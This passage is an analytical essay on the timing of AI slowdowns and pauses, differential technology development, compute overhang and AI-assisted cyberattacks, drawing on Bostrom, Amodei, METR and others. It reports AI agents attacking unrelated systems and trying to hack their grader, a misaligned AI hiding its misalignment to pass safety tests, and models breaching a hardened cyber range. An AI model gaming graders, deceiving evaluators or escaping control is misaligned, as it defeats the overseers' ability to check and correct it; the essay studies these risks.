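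These limits compare using AI now with never using it. Jones says waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk, but he doesn't model this. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would take about 13 years to reach the 4.9% limit, and a longer wait might be better. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

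Jones also finds that caring more about the future can justify a larger gamble. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and very little discounting, the acceptable risk is about 3% if death rates stay the same and 91% if they halve. Longer lives mean more people are alive at any time, and low discounting gives later lives almost full weight. This result seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk because, in Jones's model, refusing the gamble means giving up longer lives for ever. If humanity could have the same benefits a century later at a lower risk, low discounting would favour waiting.

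### What drives the disagreement

Much of the disagreement about dates is about how much of the prize people lose with each year of delay. The δ in Binder's formula can stand for any steady yearly loss, including time lost to delay or a discount on the future. The table assumes a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. Its last row comes from Bostrom's person-affecting model, which also counts the years people live before the launch.

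| What makes delay costly | Yearly loss | AI risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to use the galaxies | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |
| Natural extinction risk | 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% and a 2% discount rate | 2.1% | 17% | 21 months |
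| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |

The best date depends only weakly on the background risk. Nobody has measured that risk, and the common figure of 0.1% is little more than a guess. Lowering it almost a thousandfold, to the natural rate, only triples the wait, because by then the AI risk is so small that there is little to gain from waiting longer.

Discounting has a larger effect on the best date. If nearly all the value lies after the launch, a 2% discount rate cuts the best wait from an impersonal perspective from 29 years to less than two. Someone who counts future people but discounts their wellbeing at that rate should want almost the same date as someone who ignores them. Few utilitarians would accept this discounting, because most think it is wrong to give a person's wellbeing less weight just because it comes later.

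The models can't settle whether merely possible people count morally, but they can be used to calculate a compromise. If the background risk is 0.1%, someone who valued humanity's survival and longer lives for present people equally would wait about six and a half years. A utilitarian of the kind Bostrom described in 2003 would object that humanity's survival is vastly more valuable.

All the waits in the table are based on the assumption that delay makes AI safer. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under the impersonal model is to wait 79 years, yet this raises humanity's chance of survival only from 80% to 84%. Under the person-affecting model, it is best to launch at once. If safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is best under both models.

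Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Using forecasters' guesses, he estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. In his model, doing safety research first and then resuming development cuts this to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

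Gan's model, unlike Binder's, includes the danger that AI systems already in use add every month, so reaching the same capabilities more slowly means longer exposure to it. Gan considers a rule that limits the danger to about 1% a month and the delay to a year. Even if developers put all their computing power into safety research, it would take about 17 months to make the most capable model safe enough. If that research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could stay within both limits.

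## At what stage of development a slowdown helps most

In the models so far, safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk each year, whether or not the dangerous system exists yet. In practice, researchers can learn more from a system they can run than from one they have to imagine, which is a reason to slow down late in development rather than early. But a slowdown planned for late in development may start too late or never happen, and recent evidence suggests that the time available for one is shrinking.

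### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom's 2026 paper divides the wait for superintelligence into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that moment and large-scale deployment. During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. Once that system exists, they can test it in confined settings, adjust it and use it as a research assistant. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

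Bostrom expects the windfall to run out as researchers solve the easier problems. For the first 0.3 years of Phase 2 (a little under four months), safety work removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate is 25% for the next year, then 5% or 10% for five years, much as before AGI, and 2% after that. Together, the first 1.3 years cut the risk by 48%. At 5% a year, the slower of his two Phase 1 rates, the same cut would take more than 12 years.

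The table shows the best pause after AGI arrives, assuming that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI and again once the windfall is over. The calculation also assumes a 3% discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life after launch, and diminishing returns. The starting risk is the risk of launching today.

| Time until AGI | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
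|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 5 weeks | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when one of Bostrom's stages ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The common figure of 1.3 years therefore mostly reflects his guess about how long fast progress would last, which nobody has data on. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, and fast progress lasted three years, the best pause would be three years.

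Bostrom also lets decision-makers shorten Phase 1. Suppose the risk is 50% today and AGI is due in ten years. The best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately, if that is possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, at a risk of about 26%. Taking the full ten years to build AGI before the same pause would cut the risk to about 16%, but many people now alive would die in the meantime. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

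Both halves of that advice depend on counting only people now alive. If future generations count too, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best pause under Binder's rule is about 78 years for an AGI that arrives with a 50% risk. Waiting that long would raise humanity's chance of survival from 74% to 88%. Rushing to AGI would also be a mistake, because it would avoid about one percentage point of background risk but add ten points of AI risk. Late safety work may still be the most productive kind on this view, but that doesn't justify hurrying towards it or stopping after a year.

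A pause also becomes less attractive if near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading bioweapons or setting off a war. If the ordinary death rate doubled when Phase 2 began, the best pause length would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months for an AGI that is available now and carries a 20% risk. With a 50% risk, it would stay at 1.3 years.

In the most elaborate version, decision-makers don't know how risky the system is and must test it to find out. They first treat seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing a test. If AGI were available now, they would wait 1.4 years on average when the true starting risk was 1%, and 8.9 years when it was 99%. This flexible policy does better than any fixed date.

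But in this model, an AI can't cheat on the tests. Häggström points out that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its misalignment or how intelligent it is. A system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and decision-makers who followed the policy would then launch it early.

### What current models can teach

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical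 capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants to slow down before AGI, sooner than Bostrom does. One reason is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

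The value of studying real models can't by itself determine when a slowdown should begin, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. A slowdown has to begin before the system under study can do irreparable harm. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so an AGI in the laboratory is safe for as long as the pause lasts. The incident Amodei describes is good evidence against that assumption.

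Amodei's verdict on a slowdown in 2023 also seems too harsh. Governments could have used the time to work out how to check one another's compliance, which doesn't require a dangerous model. He himself says pacing would give society more time for public deliberation, and a slowdown then would have done that too.

### The danger of waiting for the last stage

A plan to stop at the last moment leaves little room for error, because developers may not notice when they reach AGI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If measurements lag by a few months, a company could be using an AGI to train its successor before anyone calls for a pause.

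It also leaves little time to negotiate. The most productive stage in Bostrom's schedule lasts less than four months, so rivals would need to agree on the terms beforehand. Without an agreement, the leading company can pause only until someone catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at "a small number of months". If AGI arrives with a 50% risk and a rival ends the pause after the first stage, the launch risk is 35% instead of 26%.

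In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for an urgent industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace the best human researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. A pause that began after a theft might restrain only the original developer.

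These are good reasons to doubt that a late pause will happen, but a year of early delay may still achieve much less than a year of late delay. Suppose a year of delay before AGI removes 5% of the remaining risk and a year of delay during the windfall removes 25%. If only one is possible, the late year is the better bet if it is more than 20% likely to happen. If the early year removes 10% instead, the late year has to be more than 40% likely.

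People may be able to slow development both early and late, and the early slowdown could set up the inspections and agreements that the late one needs. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful.

He lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do harm by discrediting people who warned of a catastrophe that didn't come, although it might also attract money to safety research.

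Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, and some of them can't occur together. For example, a pause that fails because development continues in other countries can't also permanently deprive the world of superintelligence. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement and ends on its own when a rival catches up.

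### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

The best-known warning on Bostrom's list is about an overhang, an unused stock of chips or ideas. If governments stop companies from training more capable models, but chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding better algorithms, the chips and algorithms accumulate. When the pause ends, developers use them all at once, and capability jumps.

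The jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have no experience of the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause could last until a dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer, where no government could control it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom made a related argument in 2014 that more unused hardware would make an intelligence explosion faster, leaving less opportunity to respond and making it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach.

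The effect of a pause depends heavily on what happens during it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the number of chips available for training normally doubles each year and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve, so effective compute grows fourfold a year. The table shows what happens when a two-year pause ends if developers can immediately use all the chips and algorithms that have accumulated.

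| During the pause | Jump in effective compute | Normal progress in the jump | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve as before | 16-fold | 24 months | None |
| Chip growth slows to 30% a year | 6.8-fold | 17 months | 7 months |
| Chips and algorithms both slow to 30% a year | 2.9-fold | 9 months | 15 months |
| Both stop improving | None | None | 24 months |

Even in the first case, a pause can be useful. If developers would have reached a dangerous capability six months into the pause, the pause delays it by 18 months. However, the first model they train afterwards could have eight times the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. Developers could avoid this by scaling up in steps, although each might be tempted to skip some to keep up with competitors.

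The overhang argument also applies to Bostrom's own late pause. With these growth rates, a four-month pause would produce only a 1.6-fold jump, but a 1.3-year pause would produce a sixfold one.

A credible pause would probably slow growth in computing power and progress in algorithms. Investors buy chips partly because they expect to train better models with them, so a pause would reduce investment. It would also make new algorithms harder to test, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Governments could limit chip production and algorithm research directly, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

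The more a pause covers, the more it slows the inputs. If it covers only the largest training runs, companies will still want chips to serve their customers, and researchers can still run small experiments and do useful algorithm research, some of which needs very little hardware. Broader limits would reduce the overhang, but they would be harder to enforce and would affect more people. The overhang is a strong objection to a long, narrow pause, but a fairly weak one to a short pause or to a long one that also covers chips.

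### How AI research by AI shortens the late window

Recursive self-improvement would leave less time for a late pause. If going from AGI to superintelligence would take two years at the historical pace of progress, it would take one year at twice that pace and about ten weeks at ten times that pace. A company that paused could not stop its rivals from continuing. A rival that was six months behind at the historical pace would catch up in three months if AI had doubled its speed.

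METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on the current pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

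The estimate is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning as a result, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

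Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI now multiplies the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They used several methods to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research skill gave July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gave a median of February 2027.

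The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the new evidence comes from one company. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They published the November update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. Another set of measurements could move the dates again. Still, even if the methods that predict slower progress are right, a pause that takes years to negotiate would come too late.

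In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one skill behind the acceleration, choosing good experiments and learning from them. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and protecting models against malicious prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

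The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Frontier models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 15 months throughout, measured against the experts' scores. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models seem to be getting much faster at finding good combinations of known methods, which could greatly speed up AI research even without brilliant ideas.

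Inventing research directions may be harder for AI models. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A proposal can be good even if nobody published anything like it, so this comparison may underrate the models.

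Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated whether better experiments could make algorithmic progress self-sustaining. They found that this was likely in a fully automated laboratory, across most of the range of assumptions they considered, but much less likely if a third of research spending still went to human researchers. The window for a late pause may therefore narrow most sharply when companies stop needing human researchers.

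A shorter window would matter less if AI accelerated safety research equally. This may not happen, because success in safety research is often hard to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four tasks. The experts had also been able to see their scores.

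Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement about safety research more directly. They asked models which of two research proposals was better, and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of good judgement, but the result gives some reason to expect safety work to speed up less than capability work. In that case, Bostrom's windfall would be smaller than he assumes unless developers stopped improving capabilities while they collected it.

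## Which technologies should arrive first

Slowing all AI development is a blunt way to make it safer. People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection exists before the danger. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this differential technological development and proposed holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), he hoped defences would be in place before many independent powers could use it to attack.

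The idea fits well with the technological completion conjecture, since it requires only a change in when technologies arrive, and a change of a few years can be enough. Suppose a weapon is due in two years and the defence against it in five, which leaves people exposed for three years. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year, and so does delaying the weapon by two years. Bringing both forward by two years leaves the exposure at three years.

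*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. The paper contrasts technologies that increase risk with safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which reduce it. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the damage, as a vaccine does once a virus is spreading. Substitutes provide a similar benefit at lower risk. Longevity medicine is partly a substitute for superintelligence, since people who expected it to extend their lives would have less reason to rush superintelligence.

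Their main precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have favoured to limit climate change. It is encouraging because it shows that changing the order in which technologies are developed can help even when the harmful one is already widespread. But it is also an easy case, because governments knew the harm coal did before they subsidised solar panels, whereas people who fund AI or virus research often have to guess where it will lead.

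### Superintelligence before or after other dangers

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even when all of them are dangerous. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that it would be better, other things being equal, to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. A successful superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence.

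Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 30% risk, and another technology carries a 20% risk, which an aligned superintelligence would remove. If AI comes first, humanity faces only the AI risk and has a 70% chance of survival. If the other technology comes first, humanity faces both risks and has a 56% chance of survival (0.8 × 0.7).

However, AI may be safer if it comes later. If its risk has fallen to x by the time it arrives, humanity's chance of surviving both technologies is 0.8 × (1 − x). This is higher than 70% only if x is below 12.5%. More generally, if the AI risk is a today and the other technology's risk is b, the other technology should come first only if the delay brings the AI risk below

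(a − b) / (1 − b)

The table gives this threshold for an AI risk that starts at 30%. The last column shows the result if an aligned superintelligence would remove only half of the other danger.

| Risk from the other technology | Threshold if AI removes all of that risk | Threshold if AI removes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 28% |
| 10% | 22% | 26% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 30% | AI should always come first | 15% |

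If safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, reducing that risk from 30% to 12.5% takes about eight years. That delay would be a poor reason to face the other danger first if hardly anyone worked on alignment during it. Bostrom and colleagues propose judging a path to superintelligence partly by how much effort goes into safety along the way, adjusted for the quality of that effort.

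The case for putting AI first also depends on superintelligence removing other dangers, but it could create some instead. Bostrom and colleagues worry that it might lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, which governments could contain only with extreme surveillance and cooperation. One company's aligned system wouldn't automatically protect people from a virus that someone designed with another company's system. If superintelligence gave no protection, any fall in AI risk would justify putting the other technology first.

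Protective technologies such as better vaccines or more secure software carry little risk of their own, so b is close to zero. By this calculation, they should come before AI if they make it even slightly safer and don't cause a long delay.

### Technologies that come in pairs

Nobody can freely choose the order in which technologies arrive, because developing one often leads to another. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling. The other technology may be a necessary step, or an application so obvious that someone is bound to pursue it. For example, *Superintelligence 27* says that work on brain emulation might produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, which is probably worse.

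When developing one technology makes another more likely, this coupling can cancel the benefit of developing them in a good order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protective technology would cut the AI risk from 30% to 20%. If it also has an even chance of leading to a more dangerous kind of AI, with a risk of 40%, the average risk is still 30%.

Bostrom was also wary of arguments that depend on predicting how other people will react. For example, someone might favour releasing a dangerous AI model early because a small disaster would frighten governments into preventing a big one. That could be true, but the disaster is much easier to predict than the response. Frightened governments might ban the wrong thing or speed up their own military projects. This kind of reasoning can justify almost any harmful act, and people who rely on it often can't explain their plans openly.

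Guessing how others will react is hard to avoid altogether. Bostrom's warning that an early pause could make people refuse a later one is one such guess. It is reasonable, but it deserves less weight than the direct effects of a pause.

### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Within AI, differential development would put safety research and defensive tools ahead of systems that can attack people or improve themselves. Developers can do some of this cheaply, for example by giving computer security teams a new model months before selling it to the public.

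Biosecurity probably needs the earliest start. An AI might help someone design a virus in days, but fitting air filters in a country's schools takes years. AI that helps people forecast or negotiate is also worth having early, since it could help governments agree on inspections before they need them. But developing these tools can also produce harmful capabilities, because a system that can work out what would persuade a diplomat could also manipulate one.

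In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme called d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential". He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filtering, secure software and systems that let internet users correct misleading posts.

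His argument is partly political. People need a powerful authority to protect them when attacking is easy, and that authority may abuse its power. If defending is easy, small communities can protect themselves, and nobody has to decide who can be trusted with dangerous technology.

Buterin emphasizes speeding up protective technologies more than slowing down dangerous ones, but he doesn't reject slowing down. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that the world prepare a way to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, in case milder measures aren't enough. Someone would have to decide when to use it, which is hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control.

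Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also put protection first, but for different reasons. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and keeping them away from dangerous people will not be enough. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks, and they call it the most neglected defence today.

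Kapoor and colleagues also think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think this is a mistake, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics also make it when they treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe.

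Unlike most other proposals, resilience helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a misaligned AI, and a country can build it without its rivals' agreement. But it works only against harms people can recover from. Backup generators make an attack on the power grid less deadly, but nothing similar would help people who had permanently lost control to a superintelligence.

The remedy is also in tension with the diagnosis, because organisations that change slowly will adopt defences slowly too, whereas a criminal gang needs nobody's approval to use a new tool. Work on resilience therefore has to begin long before the threat arrives, or something else has to delay the threat. So resilience and pacing are more complementary than Kapoor and colleagues suggest, although they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

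### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security is the best available test of these ideas, because AI already helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in.

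Zero Energy, a UK cyber test range, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

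The models began with access to the network but no login details for its protected systems. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department, which would let them control its computers. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

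*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was on duty to respond to the intrusion. An important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router let the models skip the first stage of the attack. The test was harder in one way, because the simulated network had none of the forgotten old systems that often give real attackers a way in. The results are strong evidence that AI can now defeat good fixed defences, but we can infer little from them about how it would fare against an alert security team with AI of its own.

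Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks.

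Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. (The earlier reports may not have shown it because the authorities often learn of attacks late.) Defenders therefore seem to have had a head start of a few months, which is some evidence that protection can come first.

Many organisations didn't make use of it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. For differential development to work, people have to install defences in time, not just invent them first.

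The attacks are also a clear case of a technology coupling. Attackers were using software originally written for "red teams", the specialists who test an organisation's systems by attacking them. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that for now AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker's program can detect whether a break-in worked, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a mistake can shut down the systems they are trying to protect. A person therefore has to consider each step and take responsibility for it.

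An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit a flaw after its fix appears, while a company needs 20 days to install the fix, 15 of them for approval and testing by people. The company is protected ten days before the attackers are ready. Now suppose equally good AI makes the technical work on both sides ten times as fast. The attackers need three days, but the company needs 15.5 because approval and testing still take 15, so it is exposed for 12.5 days.

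The same problem may affect AI research, since success in safety research is often hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will tend to speed up attacks and capability research before it speeds up protection, unless developers and governments deliberately counteract this.

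### When safety research makes AI more capable

The main objection to speeding up safety research also relies on couplings. A model that reliably does what people want is safer, but it is also a better product. Successful safety research therefore attracts money and competitors, which may bring dangerous AI sooner.

The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs the second scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wanted a way to give AI goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, which is a central problem in alignment.

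Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned out to be very useful commercially. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped to start the race they feared. Some add that the method hides the deeper problem by making models pleasant to use without making them trustworthy.

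In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that companies would soon have developed something similar anyway, and that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more sudden. He also argued that more ambitious alignment methods, such as using AI to help people judge other AI systems' work, needed this simpler one as a starting point.

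His first point is plausible, but it reduces the credit he can claim. If others would have developed the method a year later, his team brought forward both the commercial boom and the safety benefits by only a year. His point about sudden progress is weaker because it depends on guesses about how investors and the public would have reacted. I think his best argument is the need for a starting point, because researchers can't test methods for supervising advanced AI without a basic method to improve on.

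Whether a project like this makes the world safer depends on how much it speeds up AI. Suppose it removes 5% of the remaining risk, and other safety work removes 10% a year. If the project also brings superintelligence forward by six months, the lost safety work cancels the benefit. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes 25% a year during part of the pause after AGI arrives. Losing about two months of that period would cancel the benefit.

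Some safety work is much less likely to have this effect. Protecting models from theft or testing whether they can help build weapons does little to make them more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) suggests a way to separate progress in safety from progress in capability. It found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, so a developer can improve them just by building a stronger model. Funders could give priority to work that improves safety more than the extra capability alone would.

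A funder who refused to support anything commercially useful would rule out some of the most valuable safety work. A safety method that also improves the product may speed up AI development, but companies will adopt it voluntarily, even in a race.

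## Which route to advanced AI is safer

Which route to superintelligence comes first also matters. In 2014, Bostrom compared designing an AI from scratch with whole brain emulation. The first route has since become machine learning, in which developers write a training procedure and the program learns most of its abilities from data. A hybrid of the two routes would use some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. People could also first make themselves more intelligent, through genetics or brain implants, and then build superintelligence.

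### Copying a brain

To make a whole brain emulation, technicians would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and scan them. Software would trace the neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the resulting model. The technicians would need to know how the brain's small parts behave, but not how the brain produces thought.

*Superintelligence 27* lists three possible safety advantages of brain emulation, along with Bostrom's doubts about each. People know roughly how human minds behave, so an emulation might be easier to predict than an unfamiliar machine. But its owners could modify it, and nobody knows how a modified mind would behave. An emulation might also inherit human values, although this could require a more exact copy than paid work would, and many humans aren't very nice. The transition to advanced AI might also be slower, giving people more time to respond,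 but Bostrom wasn't sure of this, and he worried that a slow transition would leave several powers competing.

Machine learning now has a weak form of the second advantage, because language models learn partly by imitating human writing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see this as a danger in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, because an AI with superhuman abilities could do great harm even if its moral flaws and instinct for self-preservation were no worse than an ordinary person's. The same worry applies to emulations, which would have those traits in full.

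Even a safe emulation wouldn't end the danger, because someone would probably build a superintelligent AI afterwards. Bostrom calls this a second transition. The test is the same as for other dangerous technologies that might arrive before AI. If e is the risk from emulation, and a and a' are the AI risks without and with emulation first, emulation should come first only if

(1 − e)(1 − a') > 1 − a

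Suppose the AI risk without emulation (a) is 30% and the risk from emulation itself (e) is 10%. Without emulation, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If emulation cuts the AI risk to 25%, the chance of surviving both transitions falls to 67.5%, and if it cuts the AI risk to 20%, the chance rises to 72%. The break-even point is an AI risk of about 22%, so emulation has to remove more than a quarter of the AI risk to offset its own.

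Bostrom gave several reasons why developing emulation first might be safer. Emulations could be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary humans, and they might be better at controlling it. The group that developed emulation first might also have a long enough lead to build AI without much interference from rivals. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear once he included the second transition.

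The gain from 70% to 72% would disappear if research on emulation had more than a one-in-six chance of producing a brain-inspired AI with a 40% risk instead. Delay might also do more good than emulation. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the risk falls from 30% to 20% in about four years, and humanity has an 80% chance without any risk from emulation. Promoting emulation therefore makes the most sense for people who think that nobody can delay AI, or that humans won't solve the control problem without help.

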